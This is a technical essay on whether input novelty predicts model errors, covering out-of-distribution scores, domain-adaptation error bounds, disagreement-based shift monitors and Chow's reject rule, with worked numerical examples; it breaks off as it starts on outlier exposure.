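# Whether input novelty predicts when a learned policy will act wrongly

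## Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs are different things

Out-of-distribution detection is a branch of machine learning that tries to spot inputs unlike a model's training data. Engineers use it mostly for safety. A monitor runs beside the model and gives every input a novelty score, which measures how much the input differs from the training data. When the score passes a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm, and the system discards the output or hands the decision to a person. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe a self-driving car that returns control to its driver when it meets a scene unlike any in its training. Neighbouring fields such as anomaly detection and open-set recognition work on nearly the same problem. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution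 Detection*, observe that several of these fields share much the same methods and differ mainly in how they test them.

People install novelty monitors because they worry about wrong outputs, though the monitors detect unfamiliar inputs. The two often occur together, but neither implies the other.

### Classifiers and policies

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. A training procedure adjusts the function's parameters, a large set of internal numbers, until its outputs match the correct labels on many examples. A learned policy is the same kind of function, except that it takes an observation and returns an action. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained policies, including one that steers a car in a racing game from the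 game's images, by fitting a predictor to a human expert's choices.

In classification, the policy acts only once. When it acts over many steps, each action changes later observations, so a small mistake can lead the policy into situations that the expert never visited and the training data doesn't cover. Ross and colleagues showed that a policy that errs with probability ε on the expert's own observations can make as many as T²ε mistakes, on average, over T steps. If ε is 1% and T is 10, that is up to one mistake per attempt on average, compared with 0.1 mistakes for ten separate classifications.

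Judging a single action is also harder than judging a single label. When a robot fails to fold a towel, there may be no single motion to blame, so *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines failure as not completing the task. The definitions below use classifiers, where each output is plainly right or wrong. For a policy, "the task failed" replaces "the label is wrong".

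### What makes an input unfamiliar

An in-distribution input comes from the same source as the training data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. Researchers usually classify inputs by dataset. Test photographs set aside from the training collection count as in-distribution, while photographs from another collection, or altered copies of the test photographs, count as OOD.

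Covariate shift is a change in the inputs that doesn't change the correct answer, which is still one the model can give. For example, a brightened photograph of a cat is still a photograph of a cat. In the notation of *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), the distribution of inputs P(X) changes while P(Y|X), the probability of each answer given the input, stays the same. It is not always clear when inputs have changed enough to count as out-of-distribution (OOD). Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, in three steps. One network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. Nothing in the pictures settles whether they are already OOD after the first step, when the network still gets most of them right.

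In new-class shift, which much of the literature calls semantic shift, the correct answer is not among the model's possible answers. A classifier that can only answer "cat" or "dog" will be wrong about a frog whatever it returns. New-class shift and covariate shift vary independently, which *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) illustrates with a driving system. Familiar objects at night are a covariate shift, a bicycle is a new class if the system has no category for it, and that bicycle at night would be both.

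A nuisance feature is a property of the input that doesn't affect the correct answer. For medical scans, *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) lists the imaging view, the image quality and the acquisition protocol. A blurrier scan of a tumour, for example, still shows a tumour. Nuisance features matter here because novelty scores can detect them very easily. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that a simple probabilistic model of low-level image statistics detects covariate shift almost perfectly.

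### Three common signals

Most layers of a neural-network classifier turn the input x into a list of numbers, the feature vector h(x). The last layer turns those features into one raw score per class, the logits z₁, …, z_K.

The softmax function converts logits into positive numbers that sum to one, and the largest of them is the oldest and plainest signal:

$$p_{\max}(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

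The maximum softmax probability measures how far the leading class is ahead of the others. It is a confidence score, meaning a number that should be higher when the output is more likely to be right. Since *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), it has served as the softmax baseline for detecting both errors and unfamiliar inputs, with a low value as the warning sign.

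The energy score also uses the logits, but keeps information that softmax discards:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{j} e^{z_j/T}$$

T is a constant, usually 1, and at that value E is close to the negative of the largest logit. The energy therefore reflects how high the logits are overall, while softmax depends only on the gaps between them. Inputs with logits (8, 0, 0) and (3, −5, −5) have the same gaps, so both get a softmax value of 0.9993, but their energies are −8.0 and −3.0. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) give a real example from a network trained on CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number got softmax values of 1.00 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. They argue that training lowers the energy of inputs like the training data, so a high energy marks an input as unfamiliar.

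The Mahalanobis distance ignores the logits and works on the features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, run the training set through the network, compute the average feature vector μ_c of each class c, and pool the spread around those averages into one covariance matrix Σ. A new input then gets its distance to the nearest class average:

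$$D(x) = \min_c \,(h(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (h(x)-\mu_c)$$

The matrix Σ⁻¹ rescales each direction by how much the training features vary along it. If the features vary independently, a deviation of 2 adds 4 to the distance where the standard deviation is 1, but only 0.25 where it is 4. So D measures how unusual the input's features are, given the spread of the training features. D appears to have little to do with the classifier's confidence, because *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) reports that a version without the class averages works as well as the original at detecting OOD inputs.

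### The failure label

The failure label is 1 if this particular model's output on the input is wrong, and 0 if it is right. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, write it as

$$y_f(x, w, y) = \mathbb{I}\big(y \neq \hat{y}(x, w)\big)$$

where y is the correct class, ŷ the model's answer, w the model's parameters, and 𝕀 equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The w is what matters. Retrain the network from a different starting point and the same photograph can go from 1 to 0. The label "unfamiliar" has no w in it. It depends on the input and the training data, and replacing one model with another trained on the same data leaves it untouched. (The three signals do change with the model, because they are computations on its features and logits.)

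A network can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one. In examples from Guérin and colleagues, the network still labels a cat correctly at the strongest brightening but mistakes an unaltered frog from the ordinary test set for a ship.

Four measures recur in this literature, and each of them works with either label as its target:

- Precision is the share of alarms that are correct.
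- Recall is the share of targets that the alarm catches.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen target gets a more alarming score than a randomly chosen non-target, so that 50% is chance and 100% is perfect.
- FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that still pass when the threshold lets 95% of in-distribution inputs through.

A detection result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what was being detected. Liu and colleagues report that, on a CIFAR-10 network, the energy score cut average FPR95 to 33%, from 51% with softmax. They were detecting inputs from other datasets, so the result doesn't show how many of the accepted inputs the network got wrong. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, show that these scores can fail even at detecting inputs from another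 dataset. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and used the Mahalanobis distance to pick out dogs. The AUROC was only 53.7%, because the network had never needed features that separate dogs from cats. For detecting errors, Jaeger and colleagues prefer the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which also takes the model's accuracy into account.

### A flawless alarm in numbers

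Suppose a model receives 1,000 inputs, of which 100 are unfamiliar. It is wrong on 30 of the unfamiliar inputs and 45 of the 900 familiar ones. Suppose also that a novelty monitor flags exactly the 100 unfamiliar inputs.

| | Model wrong | Model right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar, alarm | 30 caught errors | 70 false alarms | 100 |
| Familiar, no alarm | 45 missed errors | 855 correct passes | 900 |
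| Total | 75 | 925 | 1,000 |

The monitor scores perfectly on every measure when the target is novelty. When the target is the failure label, it catches 30 of 75 errors (40% recall), and 30 of its 100 alarms fall on an error (30% precision). Its AUROC drops from 100% to about 66%, counting ties as half.

Novelty does help predict errors here. The model is six times as likely to err on an unfamiliar input as on a familiar one, and 100 alarms placed at random would catch seven or eight errors, compared with 30 for the novelty alarm. But familiar inputs are nine times as common, so they produce more errors in total, even at an error rate of 5% rather than 30%. Recall depends heavily on this mix, so a test set with many unfamiliar inputs makes the alarm look better. With 500 inputs of each kind and the same error rates, the model would make 175 errors, 150 of them on unfamiliar inputs, and recall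 would rise to 86% while precision stayed at 30%.

Suppose a better model replaces this one and is wrong on 5 of the unfamiliar inputs and 20 of the familiar ones. The monitor still flags the same 100 inputs, but its recall falls to 20% and its precision to 5%.

Guérin and colleagues tested the flawless alarm on real images, using the known dataset labels to simulate it. The tests covered 27 unfamiliar datasets and two network designs. For new classes, precision was 100% by definition, because the model cannot be right. But median recall was below 93%, so the alarm missed more than 7% of the errors in at least half of those tests. For covariate shift and adversarial attacks (small changes designed to fool the network), recall was even lower and precision was well below 100%.

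Real novelty monitors can be poor at detecting errors. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested a network that finds the runway in images of a landing approach. On 2,212 synthetic images of runways absent from the training set, it was wrong on 20.2% under a strict standard of accuracy. Their novelty monitor compared each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges with the range in the training images. It correctly rejected 4.1% of all images, on which the network was wrong, and needlessly rejected another 15.0%. Its recall was therefore about 20% and its precision about 21%. Since the network was wrong on about 20% of all the images, an alarm on this test set was barely more informative than one raised at random. On copies with strong added noise, the same monitor rejected every image,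 and 82% of those rejections were correct.

People still use novelty as a stand-in for error because building a novelty detector requires no examples of errors. The usual method, as Guérin and colleagues describe it, fits a model of "normal" to the training set alone and rejects whatever falls outside it. This is especially attractive in robotics, because the demonstrations used to train an imitation policy are successes. Xu and colleagues point out that collecting and labelling a broad set of failures is slow, expensive and sometimes infeasible, and that a detector trained on some failures may not recognise others. Using novelty this way depends on the assumption that a model does well close to its training data and badly far from it.

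## What theory says about changed inputs and higher error

Learning theorists study this assumption under the name of domain adaptation. They ask how well a model trained on data from one source, such as the emails of one group of users, will do on data from another, such as a new user's emails. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) proved an upper bound on the error on the new data for classifiers with two possible answers. Much of the later work starts from this bound.

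### The adaptation bound

Let S be the distribution that supplied the training data and T the distribution of the new data. The hypothesis class H is the set of all classifiers that the training procedure could return, for instance every setting of one network's parameters. For a classifier h in H, ε_S(h) is its error rate on S and ε_T(h) its error rate on T. With two classifiers in the brackets, ε_S(h, h′) is the share of inputs from S on which h and h′ give different answers, whatever the correct answer may be. The bound is

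$$\epsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{H\Delta H}(S,T) + \lambda$$

The term ε_S(h) is the ordinary test error, which anyone with labelled data from S can measure.

The HΔH-divergence measures how much the inputs have changed, but it counts a change only if classifiers in H react to it:

$$d_{H\Delta H}(S,T) = 2 \sup_{h,h' \in H} \big|\epsilon_S(h,h') - \epsilon_T(h,h')\big|$$

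Half the divergence is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the pair disagrees on S and how often it disagrees on T, so it lies between 0 and 1. Unlabelled samples are enough to estimate the divergence. The method is to mark every training input 0 and every new input 1, then train a classifier to tell them apart. This classifier must be one that outputs 1 where a given pair from H disagrees and 0 where the pair agrees. If the best such classifier misjudges 30% of the inputs of each kind, the divergence is 2 × (1 − 0.3 − 0.3) = 0.8, and it adds 0.4 to the bound. If the best one does no better than chance, the divergence is zero. With finite samples the bound gains a further term, which shrinks as the samples grow.

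The last term, λ, is the smallest combined error, ε_S(h\*) + ε_T(h\*), that any one classifier h\* in H can reach. It is small when some classifier does well on both S and T. Measuring it would require labels from T.

The proof needs one fact about disagreement. If h gives a wrong answer on some input, then any other classifier must differ there either from h or from the correct answer, because it cannot equal two different things. Averaged over inputs, this makes disagreement obey the triangle inequality, and three steps follow:

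1. On T, go by way of h\*. The error of h is at most the error of h\* plus their disagreement: ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h\*) + ε_T(h, h\*).
2. Move the disagreement from T to S. Both classifiers belong to H, so the two rates differ by at most half the divergence: ε_T(h, h\*) ≤ ε_S(h, h\*) + ½d.
3. On S, go by way of the correct answers: ε_S(h, h\*) ≤ ε_S(h) + ε_S(h\*).

Adding these up gives ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + ε_S(h\*) + ε_T(h\*), where the last two terms sum to λ. If a model has 5% error on S, ½d is 0.10 and λ is 0.04, its error on T is at most 19%.

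### New inputs without errors, and errors without new inputs

Suppose two numbers describe each picture: the width of an object, which varies evenly between 0 and 1, and the picture's brightness. The correct answer is 1 when the width exceeds 0.5. All training pictures have brightness 0.2 and all later pictures have brightness 0.9, so a novelty score that includes brightness can flag every later picture.

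Suppose H contains only rules that compare the width with a threshold. The rules with thresholds 0.4 and 0.7 disagree on 30% of the dark pictures and 30% of the bright ones. Every other pair also disagrees equally often on both sets, so the divergence is zero. The rule with threshold 0.5 makes no errors on either set, so λ is zero too. The bound then implies that a rule in H with no errors on the dark pictures has none on the bright ones.

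Ben-David and colleagues also give a cruder bound that uses the L1 divergence instead of their own. The L1 divergence compares the probabilities of every possible set of inputs, including sets that no classifier in H treats differently. In the brightness example it reaches its maximum of 2, because the probability of the set of bright pictures has gone from 0 to 1, and the bound then permits any error. They reject this measure because it is needlessly strict and cannot be estimated accurately from finite samples.

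If H also includes rules that reverse their answer when the brightness exceeds 0.5, half the divergence jumps from 0 to 1, though the pictures are the same as before. This happens because the plain rule with threshold 0.5 and the version that reverses agree on every training picture and disagree on every later one. The training data give no reason to prefer either rule, yet one is right on all the bright pictures and the other is wrong on all of them. Neural networks are flexible enough to learn either kind of rule, which is how brightening alone could ruin the accuracy of Guérin and colleagues' network.

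In the opposite case, the pictures stay the same but the correct answers are reversed, so that 1 now belongs to widths of 0.5 or less. The divergence is zero for every class H because the inputs have not changed. Any classifier is right on each picture under exactly one of the two labelling rules, so its errors on S and T add up to 1, and λ is 1. A classifier that was perfect in training is now wrong on every input, as the bound permits (0 + 0 + 1), and no novelty score can detect the change. Milder versions are common, as when two people disagree about which newsletters are spam.

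The bound is only an upper limit, so a large divergence allows high error but does not guarantee it. In the enlarged class, for example, half the divergence is 1 whichever of the twin rules training returned. The bound also applies only to average error. Suppose that 99% of the new inputs come from the training distribution and 1% are of a kind that the model always gets wrong. The rate at which any two rules disagree can change by at most one percentage point, so half the divergence is at most 0.01, and the model's overall error can rise by at most one point. Yet the model fails on every input in that 1%. The bound does not limit the error on a single input, and the rules for rejecting single inputs rest on other results.

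### What unlabelled data cannot settle

The bound is small only when the divergence and λ are both small. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that no learning algorithm given labelled data from S and only unlabelled data from T is guaranteed to succeed when just one of them is small, even under covariate shift, where each input keeps its correct answer. When both are small, success is guaranteed with or without covariate shift.

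Their example for the small-divergence case uses 2,000 closely spaced points on a line, numbered 0 to 1,999. The training data are the odd points, all with the answer 0, and the new data are the even points, all with the answer 1. H contains threshold rules, which answer 1 to the left of some position and 0 to the right. Covariate shift holds because no point occurs in both sets, so no point changes its answer. The divergence is also tiny. Two threshold rules disagree only between their thresholds, and any such stretch holds nearly equal numbers of odd and even points, so the rates of disagreement on the two sets differ by at most 0.001. Yet a threshold rule that fits the training data perfectly must answer 0 everywhere except possibly at point 0, so it errs on at least 99.9% of the new points.

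The proof keeps the odd points as they are and compares two possible worlds, one where the answer at every even point is 1 and one where it is 0. The learner receives the same labelled and unlabelled data in both. Whatever classifier it returns, its error rates in the two worlds add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or higher. The same argument applies to monitoring. On the even points, a fixed classifier that always answers 0 is always right in one world and always wrong in the other, but any novelty score gives the same values in both.

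Correcting for the change in inputs does not reliably lower the error. A common method gives more weight to training examples in regions where new inputs are frequent. In another pair of examples from the same paper, the divergence is identical and λ is small in both, but reweighting lowers the error from 100% to nearly zero in one and raises it from zero to nearly 100% in the other. Another method trains the network until its features have the same distribution on S and T. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a counterexample in which the features are aligned and the training error is low, but the error on T is not, because the features that go with each class have changed. A novelty score computed on such features would stay low despite the errors.

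Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, studied the more modest problem of estimating a given classifier's accuracy on T, without trying to improve it. They proved that, even with full knowledge of the labelled training distribution and the new input distribution, the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is identifiable only if the assumptions about the shift leave exactly one possible P(Y|X) on the new data. Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best classifier.

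Their illustration uses two overlapping bell curves, but a medical test makes the same point. Half the patients in the training data are ill. The test is positive for 60% of the ill and 10% of the healthy, so 35% of all results are positive. A classifier that answers "ill" after a positive result and "healthy" after a negative one is wrong about 25% of patients. Later, 50% of results are positive. If illness has become more common and the test is still positive for 60% of the ill and 10% of the healthy, 80% of patients must now be ill, and the error is 34%. If instead patients with a given result are as likely to be ill as before, which is covariate shift, the error is 22.5%. The unlabelled results are the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from them whether the classifier has become better or worse.

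Under covariate shift, if every new input is of a kind that also occurs in training, the error on the new inputs can be calculated by reweighting the errors on those kinds to match their new proportions. But that condition excludes the inputs a novelty monitor is meant to catch. It also helps little in practice when there are many possible inputs. Ben-David and Urner showed in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that, even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples a learner needs grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows.

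Garg and colleagues still propose an estimator, average thresholded confidence. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of held-out training inputs below it equals the model's error rate on those inputs. If the model errs on 8% of them and 8% have a confidence below 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If 21% of the new inputs then fall below 0.7, the estimated error is 21%. Across image corruptions, re-collected test sets and new subpopulations, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. Their theorem implies that it must fail on some other kinds of shift, and one cannot tell from the unlabelled data which kind has occurred.

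### Measuring disagreement instead of change

The HΔH-divergence looks for the worst pair of classifiers in the whole class, although only one classifier is in use. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, keep that one fixed. The disagreement discrepancy between the deployed model ĥ and another classifier h′ is

$$\Delta(\hat h, h') = \epsilon_T(\hat h, h') - \epsilon_S(\hat h, h')$$

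If h′ is the true labelling function, this is exactly the rise in the model's error. Nobody knows that function on T, so Rosenfeld and Garg train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the model on S and disagree with it on T. Suppose the critic disagrees with the model on 3% of inputs from S and 25% of inputs from T. The discrepancy is 22 points, so a model with 8% error on S has at most 30% error on T.

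This holds only if the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true labelling function. The assumption rests on the fact that the critic is chosen to contradict the model, whereas the correct answers are not. It is plausible when the inputs change and the labelling rule doesn't. It fails in the example with the reversed answers because S and T contain the same inputs, so every critic has a discrepancy of zero and the method would report no added error for a model that is always wrong.

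*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a monitor built on the same idea. The model's last layer gives a probability distribution over outputs instead of fixed outputs. The monitor draws many alternative sets of answers from that distribution and records the highest rate at which any set contradicts the model's main answers. It repeats this on batches of familiar data to get a range of normal values, then raises an alarm if a new batch's value is above nearly all of them. It needs no training data once the model is in use.

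The theory behind D3M assumes that the labelling rule stays the same. If the model's error then rises, the true rule is itself a classifier that disagrees with the model more often on the new data, so higher error does come with more disagreement. The lemma for the reverse claim, that more disagreement means more error, requires disagreement to rise by more than twice the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in probability that the two input distributions give to any set of inputs. No disagreement rate can rise by more than that distance, so no shift can meet the condition. Nguyen and colleagues also prove that if the highest possible disagreement on the new data is no higher than on the familiar data, D3M raises alarms for harmful shifts about as rarely as for harmless ones, however many inputs arrive. A poorly trained model makes this situation more likely.

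D3M was tested on three shifts known to lower accuracy, with a false-alarm rate of 10% or less. From batches of 50 inputs, it detected 69% of the shifts in heart-disease records from other hospitals, 74% of those in a re-collected version of CIFAR-10, and 99% of those in tissue images from other hospitals. The heart-disease figure varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points. Detectron, an older disagreement method that retrains classifiers on the original training data at each check, detected 82%, 83% and 96%. Statistical tests for shift that compare whole batches of inputs without using the model detected 5% or less of the CIFAR-10 shifts.

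Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M and other methods on hospital records, using models that predict death within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 lost little or no accuracy in later years, and D3M raised fewer alarms over those years than the other methods. When they trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and then added older ones, accuracy clearly fell and every method detected the change. A harmless shift is the more informative test, because a detector that reacts to everything would also pass a test with a harmful one.

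Half of the benchmark in *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) consists of harmless changes to the inputs. A prior-fitted network, or PFN, takes a labelled table and new rows as input and predicts the answers for the new rows without further training. The paper's monitor, CALD, briefly retrains the network's last layers to stay accurate on a small labelled set of familiar rows while changing its answers on the new batch. If the new batch resembles the familiar rows, these aims conflict and the loss on the familiar rows stays high. Otherwise, the network can do both and that loss falls, so CALD raises an alarm when the loss is unusually low.

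They ran CALD and 15 other methods on 14 shifts. The correct response was to raise an alarm on the seven shifts that lowered the network's accuracy by more than 4.8 points, and to stay silent on the other seven, which lowered it by less or raised it. The table gives CALD's share of correct responses on six of the 14 shifts for two networks, TabPFN and TabICL.

| Shift | Change in accuracy (points) | Right response | Softmax baseline | Mahalanobis distance | CALD, TabPFN | CALD, TabICL |
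|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | +9.4 | silence | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Credit Default | −2.8 | silence | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Bank Marketing | −4.4 | silence | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Camelyon17 | −8.9 | alarm | 0.97 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| Waterbirds | −11.6 | alarm | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.99 |
| Covertype | −83.5 | alarm | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Adult Income gives the clearest evidence that a change in inputs isn't always harmful. The network became more accurate on the new data, yet 12 of the 15 methods other than CALD raised an alarm every time. CALD raised no alarm there, but it did poorly on other harmless shifts, and its results depend on the network. The softmax baseline also performs closer to CALD than the novelty scores do. Averaged over the seven harmful shifts, the baseline and CALD on TabICL both raise an alarm about 95% of the time.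 Over the seven harmless ones, CALD on TabICL raises no alarm 57% of the time and the baseline 45%. CALD's figures also use learning rates selected with known shifted data, though a fixed rate gave similar detection on average.

Why CALD cannot separate harm from change perfectly follows from an identity in the same paper. Let r be the factor by which a shift multiplies the probability of an input together with its correct answer. The fall in accuracy is the average, over the training distribution, of r − 1 on the cases the model gets wrong and 0 on those it gets right. Suppose a model errs on 10% of its training distribution. If the shift makes those cases twice as common, the error becomes 20%. If it reshuffles the other 90% and leaves those cases alone, the error stays at 10%, however different the inputs look. CALD's loss responds to reshuffling anywhere, and without labels nobody knows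 exactly where the mistakes are. (The identity covers only cases that could also occur in training, so it does not apply to entirely new ones.)

Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose two signals, one for difference and one for harm. The difference signal is CALD's loss. The harm signal is the average probability that the network gives to the correct answers on familiar data, minus the average of its highest softmax probabilities on the new batch. If these averages are 0.88 and 0.70, the estimated loss of accuracy is 18 points. The combined monitor raises an alarm only when both signals are high, so the harm signal can cancel CALD's alarms but never add any. The monitor's proof assumes that the network's confidence matches its accuracy both on familiar data and on inputs far from them, and the second part of that assumption is doubtful. On a batch of house-number photographs like the one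 that Liu and colleagues' network classified with near certainty, the harm signal would stay near zero even though every answer would be wrong.

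## Rejecting the unfamiliar and rejecting the doubtful

The bounds above limit a model's average error, but a monitor has to accept or refuse inputs one at a time. The best rule depends on what the system should refuse. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. Ambiguity rejection is for inputs where the model cannot recover the correct answer, for instance because two classes overlap. Novelty rejection is for inputs that differ too much from the training examples. A filter that examines an input before the model runs can normally do only novelty rejection, because it has no access to the model's output.

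### Chow's rule

The rule for rejecting doubtful inputs comes from research on machines that read printed characters. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) looked for the decisions that minimize expected loss when wear and noise corrupt the print.

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and refusing to answer costs c, a number between 0 and 1. If the system gives answer k to input x, it is wrong with probability 1 − P(k|x), so that is also the expected cost of answering. The cheapest answer is the most probable class. Refusing is cheaper still if c is lower than the expected cost of that answer, so the system should refuse when

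$$\max_k P(k \mid x) < 1 - c$$

With c = 0.2, the system answers only when one class has a probability of at least 80%. Methods for classification with rejection do not need to estimate that probability exactly, because 88% and 96% lead to the same decision, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. A badly scaled confidence score can therefore still work if it ranks inputs in the right order and someone sets a suitable threshold.

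A trained model does not always choose the most probable class. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023) show in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* that when all inputs are in-distribution, the best rejection score for any fixed classifier is its expected loss on x. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, that expected loss is 1 − P(ŷ(x)|x), the probability that the failure label is 1, so Chow's rule is the ideal form of failure detection. The softmax baseline replaces the true probability with the network's own estimate.

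Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, showed that the error rate can be calculated from the refusal rate at each threshold c. If c rises from 0.10 to 0.11, the system starts to answer inputs whose chance of error lies between 10% and 11%. If the refusal rate falls by 2 points as a result, the error rate rises by about 0.21 points. Adding up these increases from c = 0 gives the error rate without any labels. The calculation requires correct probabilities, and a network's estimates have the least support on inputs unlike its training data.

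### The density-ratio rule

Suppose the aim is instead to separate in-distribution inputs from OOD ones, whatever the model would answer. Let π be the share of inputs that are in-distribution. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, assign the same cost to refusing an in-distribution input and to accepting an OOD one. For a given x, the expected cost of refusing is then proportional to π p(x|in), and that of accepting is proportional to (1 − π) p(x|out), where p(x|in) and p(x|out) are the densities of the two distributions at x. The system should accept when

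$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{in})}{p(x \mid \text{out})} > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

If 1% of inputs are OOD, the threshold on the ratio of in-distribution density to OOD density is 1/99, so the system refuses an input only where the OOD density is more than 99 times the in-distribution density. This rule does not use the correct answer y. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, add the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Among all tests that wrongly refuse a given share of in-distribution inputs, a threshold on this ratio misses the fewest OOD inputs, so no other score has a higher AUROC.

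The rule is hard to apply because p(x|out) is usually unknown. A common shortcut is to refuse inputs with a low p(x|in). Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), which tested a novelty measure on monitoring oil flow in pipelines, is an early example. Zhang and Wischik note that the shortcut amounts to assuming the OOD density is the same everywhere.

When that assumption is false, low density can be misleading. Suppose the training data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the OOD inputs follow a much narrower bell curve with the same mean. Most OOD inputs lie near the peak of the training density, so on average they look more typical than the training data. Zhang and Wischik cite the same effect in images, where a density model fitted to CIFAR-10 assigned higher density to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's test images.

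A more accurate density model can even be worse at detecting OOD inputs. In an example from Li and colleagues, the training data have mean 0, the OOD inputs have mean 2, and both have variance 1. Using the true training density as the score gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A density model whose mean is far too low gives 92.1%, because it assigns lower density to larger inputs and so ranks inputs in the same order as the true density ratio.

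### Two bell curves

A small example shows where the two rules agree and where they conflict. Let each input be a number x from one of two equally common classes. Class A has mean −2, class B has mean +2, and both have variance 1. The best classifier answers A below zero and B above it. Its chance of error at x is 1/(1 + e^{4|x|}), and it is wrong on 2.3% of in-distribution inputs. For the novelty rule, suppose 1% of inputs are OOD and spread evenly between −10 and 10, with density 0.05.

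| x | In-distribution density | Chance of error | Density ratio | Chow's rule (c = 0.2) | Novelty rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.054 | 50% | 1.08 | refuse | accept |
| 2 | 0.199 | 0.03% | 3.99 | accept | accept |
| 4 | 0.027 | almost 0 | 0.54 | accept | accept |
| 6 | 0.00007 | almost 0 | 0.001 | accept | refuse |

The density is about 800 times as high at x = 0 as at x = 6, but the classifier does no better than chance at x = 0. An in-distribution input at x = 6 almost certainly belongs to class B.

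Under Chow's rule, the system refuses inputs between about −0.35 and 0.35. These are 4% of in-distribution inputs, and refusing them lowers the error rate on accepted inputs from 2.3% to 1.0%. Under the novelty rule, the system refuses inputs beyond about ±5.5. These are fewer than 3 in 10,000 in-distribution inputs, and refusing them prevents almost none of the in-distribution errors.

The two rules can also reject the same inputs. If the OOD inputs cluster between the two classes, the density ratio falls near x = 0, where the classifier is also least confident. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this overlap explains why the softmax baseline is strong on both tasks. But the baseline cannot detect OOD inputs on the far side of a class, like x = 6, where softmax confidence is highest.

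Whether the system should refuse x = 6 depends on why that input appeared. Under covariate shift, where positive numbers still belong to class B, the classifier is right and refusing discards a correct answer. But if 1% of all inputs come from a third class that has mean 6 and variance 1, and the classifier has no label for that class, then about 98% of inputs at x = 6 belong to it. The classifier labels them B with high confidence.

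Chow's rule also gives the right decision here if its probabilities include the third class, because the best answer the classifier can give then has a probability below 2%. The rules conflict only when the probabilities cover just the known classes, as in a softmax over those classes. Franc and colleagues' rule for refusing both kinds of input therefore adds a multiple of the ratio of OOD density to in-distribution density to the expected loss.

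The logits may not contain the missing information. A network could learn the logits −2x for A and 2x for B, which give exactly the right class probabilities. Its energy would be about −0.7 at x = 0, −4 at x = 2 and −12 at x = 6, so x = 6 would look the most familiar of the three. Ordinary training depends only on the gaps between logits, so it doesn't necessarily make the energy follow the density.

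### How training for novelty blurs right and wrong answers

Density is a poor guide to errors even when it is known exactly. In the table, x = 4 has half the density of x = 0, but the classifier is almost always right at 4 and does no better than chance at 0. About 5% of in-distribution inputs have a lower density than x = 0. A monitor that uses a density threshold must refuse all of these inputs, nearly all of which the classifier gets right, before it refuses x = 0, the most doubtful input.

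Training a network to recognise OOD inputs can bring the same problem into its softmax confidence. Outlier exposure is a training method that adds a collection of outlier images, on which the network should be as unsure as possible. With K classes, the loss is

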